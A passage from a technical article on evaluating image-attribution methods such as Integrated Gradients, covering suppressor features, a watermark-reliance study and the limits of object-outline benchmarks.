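| Function and input | Does the function depend on x₂? | Does x₂ alone predict the label? | IG credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ at (1.5, 0.5), where x₂ is noise | Yes | No | −0.5 |
| x₁ at (1, 1), where x₂ always equals x₁ and the label | No | Yes | 0 |

Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when the goal is to check what a particular network relies on. Label information depends only on the data, so a map of it would be identical for a network that uses the marker and one that ignores it. The developer's problem is real but easy to solve. Once a map or a direct test shows that the network uses the marker, the developer can check in the data whether the marker is associated with the label.

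The label standard is also hard to apply to combinations of features. In another XAI-TRIS task, every picture contains both pieces, and the label depends on whether they have the same sign (both brighten the background or both darken it). The T has a positive sign in half the pictures of each class, so no pixel in it predicts the label on its own. Clark, Wilming and Haufe still count these pixels as important, because they built the label from the two pieces together. But if we count features that predict the label only in combination, the suppressor x₂ qualifies too, since it helps predict the label once we know x₁.

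### A watermark that only some networks rely on

In a 2026 watermark study, Clark and colleagues tested whether maps distinguish networks that rely on a feature from networks that don't. They trained some networks on pictures with a watermark that was more common on dogs than on cats, some on pictures where it was equally common on both, and some on pictures without it. They measured accuracy by how often a network ranked a random dog picture above a random cat picture.

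| Watermark in training | Score when the watermark is more common on dogs | Score when it is equally common | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common on dogs | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Equally common | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| None | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The first group's score dropped by 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the label, which shows that this group relied on the watermark. Clark and colleagues then divided the average absolute credit in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. For all five methods, including IG and GradientSHAP, whether the tested picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while what the network had learned about the watermark in training explained at most 3%.

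The maps resembled the output of an edge filter, and attribution to the watermark was much lower when low values represented bright pixels. For IG with a baseline of zero, the input multiplier can explain the lower attribution, because this encoding makes the multiplier small for bright pixels.

Some credit for the watermark was justified in every group, since even the networks trained without it scored slightly lower on pictures that had it. But a useful map should show much more credit for the first group. Taking absolute values may have hidden part of the difference. By completeness, if adding the watermark raises the "dog" score by 2 in one network and by 0.1 in another, the signed totals rise by exactly 2 and 0.1. The absolute totals may not rise by these amounts, because credits of +1 and −1 add up to 2 instead of 0. Adding up the signed credits over the watermark would be a fairer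 test of IG, though completeness doesn't ensure that the extra credit falls on the watermark. The result is still strong evidence against reading a bright watermark, in the maps people usually look at, as a sign that the network learned to rely on it.

### Why object outlines are poor ground truth

Many recent benchmarks compare attribution maps with the object's location, without planting a feature in the image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) scores 13 methods on eight networks, partly against object outlines in 1,000 photographs. *DAVE* (2026) compares its own method with IG and others on vision transformers, and measures the share of credit that falls inside a box around the object.

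*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* gives detailed results for IG on 11 networks, including two vision transformers. If experts marked 1,000 pixels in a picture, the paper's score is the share of the 1,000 pixels with the most credit that fall inside the marked area. A random ranking would score about the fraction of the picture that the marked area covers.

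| Pictures | Marked area | IG | GradientSHAP | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 18.1% | 20.1–23.5% | 19.8–23.3% | 24.7–29.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 32.8–35.8% | 32.5–35.6% | 32.0–36.7% |
| X-rays of collapsed lungs | 1.4% | 1.8–3.2% | 1.6–3.1% | 1.4–3.3% |

IG and GradientSHAP, a close relative of EG, did only slightly better than chance, although most of the networks classified the first two sets almost perfectly. The maps may be wrong, or the networks may use something outside the marked areas. The second explanation is plausible for the COVID-19 X-rays, where the marked areas are infected parts of the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks trained for this task can rely on markers elsewhere in the picture. If a network used only such a marker, a perfect map would score close to 0%, while a random one would score about 18%.

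A network can also use just part of the object, such as a cat's ears, and a correct map would then leave most of the marked area dark. However, a map that always highlights the centre can score well without using the network, because photographers tend to put their subject there. The edge filter that beat IG on Open Images photographs had the same advantage.

For these reasons, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) replaces photographs with circles, squares and triangles placed on crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books. It assumes that the network must rely on the shapes, which is more reasonable than assuming it must rely on animals shown in their usual surroundings. But some shapes are filled and others empty, and a network could tell a filled circle from an empty one from the middle pixels alone, so knowing a shape's outline still isn't enough to tell which pixels the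 network uses.

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) uses nine measures, including localization and pixel removal, to compare 15 methods on a convolutional network and a vision transformer. A version of EG that uses random noise as baselines came first on seven measures and second on the other two. The results support averaging across baselines, but they don't show how much credit goes to pixels that a network has to use. Nobody seems to have published that measurement for IG or EG on a current vision transformer, so the most direct figure is still the 69% that Zhou and colleagues found for EG on an older convolutional network.
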